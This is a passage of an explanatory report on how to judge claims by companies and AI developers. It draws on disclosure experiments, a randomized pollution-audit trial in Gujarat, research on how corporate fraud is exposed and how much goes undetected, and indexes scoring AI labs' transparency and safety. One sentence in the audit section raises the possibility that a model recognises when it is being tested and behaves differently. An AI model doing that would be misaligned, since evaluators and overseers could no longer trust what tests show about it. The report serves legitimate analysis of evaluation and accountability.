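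Even a perfect lie detector would catch only deliberate lies. It would miss mistakes that executives repeat from their staff in good faith, and accurate statements that lead listeners to infer too much.

### What people infer from silence

According to the unraveling argument, people with favourable information will disclose it, so everyone else should assume the worst of those who stay silent. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this in a simple two-player laboratory game. The sender had private information and chose whether to disclose it. The receiver then had to act with or without it.

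Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, so unraveling was incomplete. To find out why, the researchers also asked the players what they believed. On average, senders correctly predicted how leniently receivers would treat silence, and how much they withheld depended strongly on those predictions. Receivers also acted on their beliefs, but many of them mistakenly thought the withheld information was better than it was.

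A worked example, with invented numbers, shows why silence can then pay. Suppose a company's safety score is equally likely to be 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5, and the company wants readers' estimate of it to be as high as possible. Six readers in ten assume that a silent company is average and estimate its score at 3. The other four reason correctly. If companies with scores of 1 and 2 stay silent, these careful readers estimate 1.5, the average of the two. The average estimate across all readers is

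0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 1.5 = 2.4

A company with a score of 3 does better by publishing it, but a company with a score of 2 does better by staying silent, because publishing would earn it an estimate of only 2. The careful readers are right about silent companies on average, but they can't make those companies publish while so many other readers are lenient. If every reader were careful, the company with a score of 2 would publish to avoid an estimate of 1.5, and readers could then infer that a silent company had a score of 1.

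Jin and colleagues found this lack of scepticism where receivers did not get repeated feedback. A player who repeatedly learns what silent senders were hiding can notice that it was usually bad. Readers of AI companies' documents rarely get this feedback, because a score that a developer leaves out of a system card usually stays unpublished. They could create some by recording which results are missing and checking them if a later document or an outside test reveals them.

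Drawing a conclusion from silence is simpler in this game than in real life, because the receiver knows that the sender has the information and can see that it is missing. A system card reports many results, so a reader may not notice that one is absent. This should make real readers even less sceptical than the players. On the other hand, a real company may have a legitimate reason for silence, and some readers, such as investors' analysts and specialist journalists, have more practice with company documents than players have with a new game. The experiment is therefore good evidence that people can be not sceptical enough of silence, but we can't use it to work out how much to mark down a particular developer for a missing score.

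### The audit trial in Gujarat

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year trial run with the pollution regulator in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. The trial tested whether it matters who chooses and pays an independent checker.

Gujarat has required yearly environmental audits of plants with high pollution potential since 1996. Under the ordinary system, each plant in the study's category hires and pays a private audit firm. The auditors visit for about a day in each of three seasons, measure pollutants in the plant's waste water and boiler exhaust, and report to the plant and the regulator. On paper, audit teams must have technical qualifications and renew their certification every two years, a firm may audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and auditors who file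 inaccurate reports can lose their certification.

Before the trial, plants, auditors and regulators all told the researchers that the system produced unreliable information. Plants also reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the study, cost roughly 40,000. The researchers concluded that auditors often skipped some measurements.

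The trial covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers picked about half at random for a new system with four changes:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- They paid auditors from a central fund. The flat fee of 45,000 rupees was high enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, typically about ten days after the audit. The researchers called these visits backchecks.
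- In the second year, they tied pay to accuracy as measured by the backchecks. The most accurate half of auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The researchers also ran backchecks at a sample of plants under the ordinary system, without warning the auditors or sharing the results with the regulator. They could then compare the auditors' reports with measurements someone else took in the same place soon afterwards.

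Reports under the ordinary system looked suspicious even before this comparison, because 73% of the auditors' readings for airborne particles lay between 75% and 100% of the legal limit. Only 19% of backchecks fell in that range, and 59% were above the limit, compared with 7% of the auditors' readings. This showed that auditors were inventing figures that made plants look just compliant. Without the backchecks, the bunching could have had an honest explanation, since plants might have cleaned up just enough to comply. Outsiders could in principle look for similar bunching below the danger thresholds in AI companies' reports, but there are still far too few frontier models for a pattern to stand out.

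The table gives the results for all pollutants together.

| | Ordinary system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the limit, according to backchecks | 55.7% | 61.5% |
| Readings within the limit, according to auditors | 84.5% | 66.9% |
| Difference, in percentage points | 28.8 | 5.4 |
| Chance that a reported pass was a real one | 66% | 92% |

The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. The last row is calculated from the others, assuming for simplicity that auditors never reported a clean reading as a violation. On that assumption, the likelihood ratio of a reported pass rose from about 1.5 to about 7. A pass was only slightly better evidence than a bare reassurance when plants bought their own audits, but it was strong evidence under the new rules.

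The improvement came from the same firms reporting differently, not from replacing dishonest firms with honest ones. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at the same time. Duflo and colleagues compared each firm's readings under the two systems and found that those taken under the new system were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance. A firm's good reputation is therefore not enough to judge an audit by, because the same firm may report differently depending on who hired it.

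Plants responded to the more accurate reports by polluting less. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings are spread) lower at plants in the new system than at the others. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The overall estimate depends partly on a few very dirty plants under the ordinary system. It falls to 0.14 or 0.11 when the researchers cap the most extreme readings, though they had evidence that these readings were genuine.

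The share of readings within the limit did not rise significantly, because the reductions came almost entirely from the dirtiest plants. Those plants were the most likely to be penalized if auditors reported accurately. The regulator threatened closure or cut off power in more than 70% of cases where pollution exceeded ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where it was less than 1.5 times the limit. Better audits reduced pollution where penalties were likely, and seem to have had little effect elsewhere.

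### Which parts of the reform mattered

The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so we can't tell from the trial how much each one contributed, or whether central payment alone would make auditors honest. There is some evidence that paying for accuracy had an effect. The pollution levels that auditors reported under the new system jumped at the start of the second year, when the bonuses began, with no such jump among the other plants. But this compares two periods, and the researchers did not assign the bonuses at random, so something else might have changed at the same time.

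Duflo and colleagues argued that each part of the reform depends on the others. If auditors earn more but nobody checks their work, they can keep the extra money or hand some of it back to the plant. If someone checks their work but plants still choose them, a reputation for leniency still wins them clients. If a regulator assigns auditors but the fee doesn't cover the cost of measuring, they will still be tempted to invent the numbers.

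Evidence from financial markets also suggests that who pays for a rating can affect it. Duflo and colleagues cite Strobl and Xia, who compared credit ratings of the same companies from two agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the first agency seemed to have more business at stake. Duflo and colleagues believed that all third-party audit markets have poor incentives to tell the truth, and in every such market they knew of, the audited party hired the auditor directly. They cautioned that their measured results might not apply to other industries or countries, and that backcheckers might begin to collude with auditors after more than two years.

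AI developers commonly choose their own outside evaluators, so the Gujarat result is relevant to them, but the remedy would be harder to apply because it depended on repeat measurements. Two teams could sample the same outlet with the same equipment and compare the results with a legal limit, so a large and systematic gap between their readings was good evidence of false reporting. Some AI tests can be checked this way, because a second evaluator with access to the same model can rerun the same tasks. There is no comparable instrument or limit for judging whether the risk from a model is low. Honest reviewers can disagree about that even when they share the data, as METR and Anthropic did over the early warning threshold. A regulator could hardly pay evaluators by their accuracy without an agreed answer to check their judgements against.

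Random assignment would also cost more. An environmental auditor can measure a new plant's emissions in a day, whereas METR spent 11 weeks on Anthropic's internal data. Duflo and colleagues suggested assignments longer than a year for complex work such as financial auditing, where a newcomer has to learn the client's books, and AI evaluation may need the same. They also thought recent American experience showed that even a very concentrated market needs a regulator's oversight to keep reports reliable, although auditors with few competitors may care more about their reputation for accuracy and so report more honestly.

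Advance notice is a problem for both pollution audits and AI evaluations. Plants in Gujarat knew when the auditors were coming, and could have turned on their pollution controls or run their boilers more gently that day. Backcheckers avoided this problem by arriving unannounced. An AI evaluator can also avoid warning the developer, but that won't help if the model can recognise a test and behave differently.

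## How corporate misstatements are found and corrected

The researchers in Gujarat caught false reports by sending someone to measure the same pollution again. Outsiders can seldom repeat a company's measurements, so they depend on someone exposing its misstatements. A misstatement is a false or misleading statement, or an omission that makes a statement misleading, whether intentional or not. The best evidence on how misstatements are found concerns what companies tell investors, because lawsuits and regulators have left a long record of those cases. Economists have used that record to work out who exposes misstatements and how many stay hidden.

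### Who exposed fraud at large American companies

*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2009) traced how frauds at large US companies came to light between 1996 and 2004. The study started with 2,171 lawsuits in which shareholders accused a company of misleading them. It kept suits against US companies with at least $750 million in assets, and dropped those that judges dismissed, that settled for less than $3 million, or that seemed to lack merit for other reasons. This left 216 cases, including Enron and WorldCom. The study calls them frauds for short, but they settled before a verdict, so some may have been gross negligence or honest mistakes.

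For each case, the researchers read about 800 news articles to find out who started the exposure. The press called Sherron Watkins Enron's whistleblower, but the researchers credited the Texas edition of The Wall Street Journal. Short sellers, who profit when a share price falls, have reasons to hide their part in an exposure, so the researchers credited them whenever short selling had been unusually high in the three months beforehand.

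In 64 of the 216 cases, the company's managers or board revealed the problem, usually after a change of management or a financial crisis. The table shows who exposed the other 152. The last column gives more weight to cases with larger settlements and fines. SEC stands for the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator.

| Who exposed the fraud | Cases | Share of cases | Share weighted by penalties |
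|---|---|---|---|
| Employees | 26 | 17.1% | 16.8% |
| Short sellers | 22 | 14.5% | 13.9% |
| Financial analysts | 21 | 13.8% | 15.9% |
| Industry regulators and other agencies | 20 | 13.2% | 9.3% |
| News media | 20 | 13.2% | 23.5% |
| Auditors | 16 | 10.5% | 7.4% |
| The SEC | 10 | 6.6% | 5.7% |
| Clients or competitors | 7 | 4.6% | 1.8% |
| Shareholders | 5 | 3.3% | 3.5% |
| Law firms | 5 | 3.3% | 2.3% |

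Employees exposed more frauds than any other group, though no group dominated. Agencies that regulate industries such as drugs or aviation exposed twice as many as the securities regulator did. Journalists mattered most in the largest cases, probably because exposing a famous company does more for a reporter's career.

The true share for employees may be higher, because some may have secretly tipped off a journalist or an analyst who then got the credit.

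### Access to information and money rewards

Employees and industry regulators learn about frauds in the course of their normal work, while short sellers and lawyers usually have to start from public documents. Dyck and colleagues compared the ten groups across the 152 cases and found that groups without inside information were 15 percentage points less likely to expose a given fraud. The comparison is crude because it counted only employees and auditors as having inside information. When the researchers gave larger cases more weight, the effect became too uncertain to distinguish from zero, perhaps because outsiders are willing to search longer for a large fraud.

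Money had a larger effect. Groups that stood to gain financially were 23 percentage points more likely to expose a fraud. Apart from short sellers, the main example is healthcare employees. Under the US False Claims Act, someone who reports a fraud against the government can collect 15 to 30% of the money it recovers, and the government pays for much of American healthcare. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in healthcare and 14% of those in other industries.

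The researchers considered other explanations for this gap. A smaller share of suits was frivolous in healthcare than elsewhere, which suggests that the gap doesn't come from rewards attracting baseless accusations. The gap also remained after they allowed for how heavily each industry was regulated and how many layers of management its companies had. But the sample is small. The percentages imply that employees exposed about 7 of 17 healthcare frauds, so a few more or fewer cases would change the result substantially.

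Employees who blew the whistle without a reward risked a lot for little gain. More than a third of employee whistleblowers kept their names out of the press. Of those whose names became public, 82% said they had been fired, had quit under duress or had lost significant responsibilities. By contrast, the whistleblowers in three cases that had paid out under the False Claims Act received $35 million, $35 million and $70 million.

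### Why auditors and the SEC found so few

Auditors see a company's books and the law requires their work, but an audit has a narrower purpose than many investors assume. In 2005, the head of one of the four largest accounting firms described it as an attestation that the accounts are accurate, based on information the company provides. About four in ten of the frauds in the sample didn't involve false accounts, and auditors exposed very few of those.

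Auditors also had poor incentives to expose fraud. Half of those who did lost the client within about a year, compared with about 15% of auditors whose client's fraud came out some other way, and 5% of auditors of large companies in general. Dyck and colleagues found no clear evidence that exposing a fraud won an auditor new clients. Before 2002, a company's managers usually chose its auditor, much as polluting plants in Gujarat chose theirs.

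The SEC had a duty to look for fraud, but it could not see inside the companies and had a limited budget for the search. The researchers compared this kind of search to looking for a needle in a haystack.

These shares changed after Congress passed the Sarbanes–Oxley Act in 2002, following the Enron scandal. The act gave the SEC more money and put independent directors in charge of hiring auditors. Auditors' share of exposures rose from 6% before the act to 24% after it, and the SEC's rose from 5% to 10%. The act also protected whistleblowers from dismissal, but employees' share fell from 18% to 13%. So many rules changed at about the same time that nobody can say which one had which effect.

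The sample contains only frauds that became public, so it leaves out any that auditors prevented or stopped early. Audits may therefore be useful even though auditors exposed a small share of the frauds in the sample.

### Estimating how many frauds stay hidden

The sample also leaves out frauds that nobody discovered. To estimate how many there were, the same economists needed a group of companies whose frauds nearly all came out. *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) uses the former clients of Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron and about a fifth of all large listed US companies.

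Andersen collapsed after the Enron scandal broke in late 2001. Its clients had to find new auditors, who had strong reasons not to inherit another scandal. Journalists and short sellers also searched these companies for similar fraud. Nobody had expected the collapse, so companies that were already misreporting could not have prepared for the extra scrutiny.

Let *f* be the share of companies committing fraud, and *d* the share of those frauds that normally come to light. Among companies with other auditors, the share exposed is *f* × *d*. If fraud was equally common among Andersen's clients, and the extra scrutiny exposed all of it, the share exposed among them is simply *f*. Dividing the first share by the second gives

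*d* = share exposed among other companies ÷ share exposed among former Andersen clients

The researchers can therefore estimate *d* without knowing how common fraud is. For each of four measures of misconduct, they compared 353 former Andersen clients with 2,404 other large companies, counting frauds that began before December 2001 and came to light by the end of 2003. The number of companies in each group below is calculated from the published totals and ratios.

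| Measure | Former Andersen clients | Other companies | Share normally detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Securities fraud exposed by auditors | 7 (2.0%) | 14 (0.6%) | 0.29 |
| Corrected accounts, excluding clerical errors | 51 (14.4%) | 117 (4.9%) | 0.34 |
| All securities fraud suits that passed the filters | 15 (4.2%) | 48 (2.0%) | 0.47 |
| SEC enforcement over accounting | 13 (3.7%) | 46 (1.9%) | 0.52 |

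The lowest estimate rests on only seven former Andersen clients. Dyck and colleagues prefer an estimate of 0.33 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 0.45), which means that about one fraud in three comes to light. It combines the first two measures, because new auditors were most likely to find those kinds of misconduct. Combining all four measures gives 0.38.

Between 1998 and 2005, an average of 3.4% of large companies were committing a securities fraud that later came to light. If a third of such frauds come to light, about 10% of large companies were committing securities fraud in an average year, with an interval of 7% to 14%. These figures count alleged frauds, as in the earlier study.

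The 10% figure depends on the choice of detection estimate. The 3.4% comes from securities suits, and dividing it by 0.47, the researchers' own estimate of the share detected for such suits, gives 7%. They preferred 0.33 because some securities frauds have nothing to do with the accounts. For example, shareholders sued the auction house Sotheby's for not disclosing that its revenue depended on illegal price-fixing. A new auditor would probably miss that kind of fraud, so it could have stayed hidden even at Andersen's former clients. The argument is reasonable, but it applies a ratio measured mostly on accounting problems to a wider class of misconduct.

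The same method suggests that 41% of large companies misreported their accounts in an average year. That figure includes many minor violations, so it is not a rate of serious fraud.

### What could bias the estimate

If the extra scrutiny missed some frauds, the true detection rate is lower than the estimate. For example, if it exposed 80% of the frauds at former Andersen clients, the share normally detected would be 0.33 × 0.8, or about 0.26. Scrutiny of other companies probably rose after Enron, which would also make the estimate too high. Dyck and colleagues therefore regard their figures as a lower bound on hidden fraud.

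The opposite error would arise if Andersen's clients had been more dishonest to begin with. The researchers checked this with eight measures for 1998–2000, and Andersen's clients were not significantly worse on any of them. Corrected accounts were slightly more common among Andersen's clients (16.4%, compared with 13.7% for other companies), but the difference could be due to chance. Even if it were real, it would raise the estimate for corrected accounts only from 0.34 to about 0.40.

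The researchers also compared the two groups in 2004–2006, when the special scrutiny should have faded, and found no significant difference in exposure rates. This suggests that Andersen's former clients were not unusually prone to fraud, and that the scrutiny had exposed frauds that would otherwise have stayed hidden, rather than just exposing them sooner.

These checks do not rule out the possibility that a nervous new auditor might insist on correcting figures that another competent auditor would have accepted. If so, some of the extra corrections at former Andersen clients would reflect stricter judgement rather than hidden misconduct, and the true detection rate would be higher than one third.

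### Tips and time to detection

The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body for fraud investigators, published more recent figures in *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026). The report covers 2,402 cases of people defrauding the organisation they worked for, across 143 countries and territories. Tips exposed 43% of the frauds, nearly three times as many as internal audits, the next most common source. Employees gave 55% of the tips, customers 21% and suppliers 11%. The typical fraud went undetected for 12 months, but the typical fraud involving false financial statements went undetected for 24.

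These cases come from a voluntary online survey of ACFE's certified examiners, so they are not a random sample of fraud. Each respondent described the largest case they had investigated between January 2024 and September 2025. The investigation had to be complete, and the examiner had to be reasonably sure who was responsible. The survey therefore leaves out small frauds, unsolved ones and those nobody noticed. Since undetected frauds are still running, the typical fraud probably lasts longer than 12 months.

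The survey is also mostly about theft from employers. Only 6% of its cases involved false financial statements, the kind of fraud closest to a company misleading the public. In both the survey and the American lawsuits, people close to a fraud were an important source of information, but we can't tell from either set of cases how often such people stay silent.

### Looking for deception in executives' words

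If most misstatements stay hidden, it would help to detect them from public statements alone. The experiments on lie detection showed that people do barely better than chance at this, but a computer can compare thousands of statements. Larcker and Zakolyukina (2012) used computer models to look for deception in earnings calls, in which executives discuss results with analysts. They labelled a call deceptive if the company later had to make serious corrections to the accounts discussed, and truthful if it did not, then looked for differences in the executives' words. Their models did only slightly better than guessing on new calls.

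As with people's own judgements, a small gain in accuracy helps little when most speakers are honest, because most of the calls a model flags will be truthful. An investigator with time to examine a few companies might still use the flags to decide where to start.

The labels are also unreliable. If companies eventually correct only a third of their misreported accounts, many of the calls labelled truthful were deceptive, and the model is partly learning what distinguishes executives whose companies get caught.

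### How companies correct the record

A company formally corrects false accounts by issuing a restatement, which replaces the past figures with new ones. US companies file amended reports with the SEC, so outsiders can find them. A restatement doesn't show that anyone lied. An acting chief accountant of the SEC argued in 2006 that well over half of the errors behind recent restatements were ordinary record-keeping failures or simple misapplications of the rules.

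Companies can also correct themselves more quietly. Of the 132 cases that Dyck and colleagues classed as involving the accounts, 116 led to a restatement, but in six the company took a one-time charge instead. A company can change an old figure or sentence in its next report without drawing attention to it, and readers will notice only if they kept the earlier version. Nobody has a reliable count of such revisions because readers miss some of them.

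In the 152 cases that outsiders or employees exposed, the median total of settlements and fines was $34 million, while a few very large cases such as Enron raised the mean to $198 million. The companies' insurers, auditors and banks paid part of these sums. Settlements rarely establish what happened, because they almost never include an admission of wrongdoing. Insurance for directors and officers doesn't pay out if a court finds fraud, so defendants have a strong reason to settle first.

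Loss of reputation can cost a company more than the fines. Dyck and colleagues summarise Karpoff, Lee and Martin (2008), who estimated that a company loses about 25% of its market value when its fraud comes to light, almost all of it because of damage to its reputation. Investors, suppliers and customers no longer trust the company, so they demand better terms or go elsewhere, and its future profits fall.

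This should deter fraud, but less than one might expect from the 25% figure. If one fraud in three comes to light, the expected loss is about 8% of the company's value. Shareholders bear most of that loss, and the managers who decide what to say may own only a small part of the company, so they may gain from a misstatement even when the company can expect to lose.

### What carries over to AI developers

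The finding most relevant to AI developers is that a clean record is only weak evidence of honesty. If 10% of companies are committing fraud and one fraud in three comes to light, a company that nobody has exposed still has about a 7% chance of committing fraud. These figures describe large listed companies around 2000, and nobody has measured the equivalent for AI developers, but the same reasoning applies wherever misstatements can go unexposed.

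Access to information should matter for AI safety claims too. People who work at a developer, or deal with it closely, are better placed to notice a false claim than a regulator who has to start from the published documents. Whether they speak up will depend partly on what they stand to gain or lose.

Financial accounts, however, are easier to check than most safety claims. Companies must prepare their accounts by set standards, so "revenue" means roughly the same thing from one company to the next, and listed companies must have their accounts audited every year. When a new auditor took over one of Andersen's clients, it could apply the same standards to the same books and see whether the figures were right. No comparable standard defines "low risk" for an AI model, and usually no law requires an independent audit of the claim.

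False financial accounts also tend to be exposed eventually, because the company can't pay its bills with money it only claimed to have. A false claim that a disaster is unlikely may never be exposed this way, because the disaster may not happen for years.

Short sellers and financial analysts together exposed 28% of the American cases, but they mostly study publicly traded companies, so they have less reason to watch AI developers that are still private. If Anthropic and OpenAI complete their planned share sales, they will attract more of this scrutiny. It will probably focus on claims that affect the share price, including safety claims if investors expect accidents or regulation to be costly.

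Reputational damage may also deter false safety claims less than it deters cheating investors or customers. A company that cheats its investors or customers loses their business because they fear being cheated again. But an unsafe AI model may harm people who are neither, and customers satisfied with the product may have little reason to leave.

Delay also matters more for AI safety claims. If a false claim went undetected for two years, as false financial statements typically do in ACFE's cases, the model it described would probably be obsolete by then. Anthropic went from Claude Mythos Preview to Mythos 5.2 in about seven months. A correction could still help readers judge the developer's newer claims, but it would come too late for decisions about the old model.

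The closest parallels to safety claims are the frauds that did not involve the accounts. Dyck and colleagues report one in which shareholders accused Ascend Communications of announcing that it would ship a new modem before a competitor, despite strong signs that it could not, including from the supplier that was supposed to make it. No accounting standard covered the announcement, but it named a product and a timetable that outsiders could check. Outsiders can check much less when an AI developer says only that its models pose a low risk.

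## Scoring what AI developers publish

Outsiders who cannot check whether a model's risk is low can still check what its developer has published. Several research groups do this systematically, using a list of indicators such as whether a company discloses its risk thresholds. They collect each company's documents, judge them against the list, invite the company to respond, and publish a score.

Two such studies cover most frontier developers. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on how much they disclose. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, published its *AI Safety Index*, in which seven experts graded nine companies on how responsibly they develop and release AI.

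### Counting disclosures

The transparency index has 100 indicators worth one point each. Twenty concern training data, five concern the model's risks, and five concern the measures a company takes to make the model safer. The rest cover topics such as computing power, terms of use and who the customers are. A company can therefore score well without publishing much about safety.

The researchers set rules for what earns a point. In earlier editions, any clear description of a model's capabilities earned a point, even if it was incomplete. In 2025, the company had to list the capabilities it had deliberately trained for in the later stages of development. To earn the point for a repeatable test, a company must release the code and the prompts. Other rules are lenient. A company that doesn't know how much energy its training used because it rented the computers gets the point if it says so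 and names the firm that does know.

Seven companies, including Google, Meta and OpenAI, wrote reports about themselves for the index. Anthropic, xAI and four others did not, so the researchers compiled theirs from public documents. Two team members then scored each of the 1,300 items independently and agreed on 89.4% of them, though two people awarding points at random at the average rate would agree about half the time. The two scorers settled the other 138 items, nearly 11 per company, by discussion.

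Each company then had a week to reply. On average, a company clarified or corrected 19 items, and its score rose by 9.7 points. A gap of five or ten points between two companies may therefore mean only that one put more effort into its reply.

### Grading by experts

The safety index has 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, governance, information sharing, and "existential safety", which means plans for controlling future AI that could match or exceed human abilities. The institute's staff prepared evidence sheets from company documents, news reports, benchmark results and a survey that five of the nine companies answered. The experts graded the domains they knew best and chose their own weights for the indicators. The institute then averaged their grades on the American grade-point scale, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F.

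Experts can give more credit for a demanding test than for a trivial one, whereas a count of disclosures largely ignores quality. But the institute keeps individual grades confidential, so readers can't see how much the experts agreed. On governance at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, some experts thought there was little to evaluate, while others pointed out that nobody had reported retaliation against whistleblowers there.

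The institute says it chose panellists for their expertise and lack of conflicts of interest. But some of its indicators measure companies' opinions. One records whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. A company that thinks such a ban is bad policy could lose credit, however careful it is.

### Why the rankings differ

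Eight companies appear in both studies. The table ranks them against each other and leaves out the companies that only one study covered.

| Company | Safety index score | Place in safety index | Place in transparency index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | 1 | 1 |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | 2 | 3 |
| Google | 2.01 | 3 | 2 |
| Meta | 1.32 | 4 | 5 |
| Alibaba | 0.87 | 5 | 6 |
| xAI | 0.65 | 6 | 8 |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | 7 | 4 |
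| Mistral | 0.33 | 8 | 7 |

DeepSeek's scores vary the most. The Chinese company, which lets anyone download its model, earned 75% of the transparency points for basic information about the model, 44% for computing power, and none for monitoring the model after release. The safety panel found neither danger tests nor a safety framework and gave DeepSeek an F in both domains.

Google scored 41 for transparency and OpenAI 35, but OpenAI did better on the items closest to safety. OpenAI earned three of the five points for risks and four of the five for safety measures, while Google earned one and two respectively. Google's total was higher because it disclosed more about where its training data came from and how it releases models. Wan and colleagues scored models that the companies were offering in May 2025, while the safety panel had evidence up to 3 June 2026, so some of the disagreement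 between them may also reflect real changes during that year.

IBM, which the safety index doesn't cover, scored 95 on the transparency index, the highest score in its history. The two next-highest scorers, Writer and AI21 Labs, also sell mainly to businesses. Wan and colleagues suggest that business customers want to know more about a model before they build products on it. If that is right, a high score partly reflects who a company's customers are.

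### Comparing one edition with the next

The average transparency score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 41 in 2025. The fall may overstate how much more secretive companies became, because the researchers changed the criteria in 2025. They kept only nine indicators unchanged, adapted 36 and wrote 55 new ones, making several harder to satisfy. They also added xAI and Midjourney, which scored 14 each and lowered the average. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* acknowledges the change in criteria.

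Companies that stopped publishing particular facts provide better evidence of a real decline. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed the computing power, energy and carbon emissions behind its model in 2024 but not in 2025. The large falls at OpenAI (14 points), Meta (29) and Mistral (37) are harder to interpret because both the companies' behaviour and the questions changed.

The safety index is easier to compare over time, since 35 of its 37 indicators also appeared in the previous edition, in December 2025. Meta rose from D to D+, while xAI and DeepSeek fell from D to F. But xAI had declined to answer the survey for the first time since the first edition, so the experts had less information about it. OpenAI's apparent fall from C+ to C may be due to rounding. A C+ is worth 2.3, and the institute lists OpenAI's 2.28 as a C in its table but as a C+ in its text.

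Both studies also go out of date quickly. The safety panel's evidence on Anthropic's danger tests came from Claude Opus 4.7, which the company has since replaced several times.

### Grading safety frameworks

SaferAI, a non-profit research organisation, rates developers' safety frameworks on four questions drawn from risk management in other industries. Has the company looked for risks systematically? Has it turned them into measurable thresholds? Does it say what it will do when a model reaches one? Who has the authority to carry out that response? SaferAI last updated its ratings in July 2026.

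The Future of Life Institute used the same four questions and drew on evidence from SaferAI, but its own panel did the grading. Agreement between the two organisations about a company therefore counts for less than if each had gathered its own evidence.

Five of the nine companies had published a framework. Anthropic's received a B-, the highest grade, for its detailed definitions, thresholds and account of how harm might occur. OpenAI's received a C+, Google DeepMind's a C, Meta's a C- and xAI's a D. The panel was most troubled that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause if they came close to certain danger levels. Anthropic, for example, had committed to pausing on its own, but now promises only to consider it, depending on what competitors do. The panel also found that few thresholds are numerical, so outsiders can't tell what result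 would oblige a company to act. It criticised unclear authority as well, since OpenAI's leadership can override the company's Safety Advisory Group and panellists could not tell who at Google DeepMind has the final say on frontier safety.

DeepSeek, Mistral, Alibaba and Z.ai had no framework, and each received an F or a D-. The institute cautions that Chinese companies may publish fewer voluntary commitments partly because Chinese regulators expect different things of them. A company that obeys a strict rule could protect the public better than one that publishes a loose promise, but it would score lower in a study of published frameworks.

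A good grade also does not mean that a company followed its framework, which is [a separate question]().

### Whether the tests support the conclusions

A system card usually bases a judgement about risk on test results. To assess that reasoning, readers need to know how the company tested the model and what results would have worried it. The transparency index shows how much of this information was missing for mid-2025 models.

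| What the company published | Companies, out of 13 |
|---|---|
| Results of capability tests | 12 |
| A list of the risks it considered | 9 |
| Results of risk tests done before release | 4 |
| Evidence that its safety measures work | 3 |
| Code and prompts for repeating the capability tests | 2 |
| Code and prompts for repeating the risk tests | 1 |
| How far the training data overlapped with the tests | 0 |

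Companies have a commercial reason to publish capability results, because high scores attract customers, but risk results could be used against them in court. Stanford HAI's annual survey, the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), also notes that developers of frontier models rarely report results on responsible AI benchmarks. Some companies have improved since Wan and colleagues did their scoring. By June 2026, Google DeepMind and Meta were publishing results from tests for biological and cyber risks.

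The last row matters because a model that saw a test during training may have memorized the answers. This would make the model look more dangerous than it is on a test of dangerous knowledge, but it could make the model look safer than it is on a test of whether it refuses harmful requests.

McCaslin and colleagues (2025) proposed a reporting standard called STREAM to help developers fill such gaps, starting with tests for chemical and biological dangers. Developers who follow it explain which threat a test is relevant to, how they built and scored it, how hard they tried to draw out the model's full ability, how the model and human experts performed, and how the results led to the conclusion. Critics can use the same list to find where a system card's argument is incomplete. A complete report can still reach the wrong conclusion, but readers are more likely to notice.

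Readers also need to know whether the company released the same model it tested. The Future of Life Institute found that Google DeepMind had changed Gemini 3.1 Pro after its last round of safety tests, though the company described the changes. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta released the versions they had tested for biological and chemical risks.

### Tracing one conclusion to its evidence

Anthropic concluded in its 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.7 that the model "does not cross the Automated R&D capability threshold", meaning it had not automated AI research to the degree Anthropic's policy treats as dangerous. The institute's summary of the card lets readers follow the reasoning.

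| Step | What Anthropic reported | What a reader would need to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Test of speed | The company tracked its models' progress on its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks | The scores, and how Anthropic's version differs from the public one |
| Threshold for speed | A sustained doubling of the pace of progress | How long a doubling must last to count |
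| Result | No sustained doubling | The measured pace, with its margin of error |
| Test of replacement | An official considered how staff used the model in their daily work | What the official saw, and which staff disagreed |
| Threshold for replacement | The model could fully substitute for research scientists and engineers | What the official would accept as full substitution |
| Result | The model did not seem close, especially for senior staff | A second judgement by someone with the same access |

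The official was Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the company's safety framework. The judgement about replacement was qualitative and drew on conversations with employees and observation of their research. Anthropic also tested the model on research tasks, but did not use the results to decide whether it had crossed the threshold. Staff surveys and case studies of the model's failures served only as supporting evidence.

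This may have been sensible, because a model could do well on short tasks without being able to replace a scientist, and people who work with it every day may notice weaknesses that no test covers. But outsiders can't check an official's impressions the way they can check a test result, by repeating the task.

The trace also shows what a good grade can miss. The safety index calls Anthropic's tests of autonomous research solid, yet Anthropic's conclusion about Opus 4.7 did not rest on the research tasks. The panel also credited Anthropic's framework for having a Responsible Scaling Officer. Making one person responsible helps outsiders know whom to hold to account, but not whether that person's judgement was right.

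The reasoning in OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 is easier to follow. The company judged the model's biological capabilities to be "High" but below "Critical", partly because its results on laboratory and design tasks fell short of numerical thresholds that OpenAI had set in advance. Readers can compare the results with the thresholds, but they still have to take OpenAI's word that the tasks are good proxies for the ability to cause a biological catastrophe.

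### When a company's own model does the measuring

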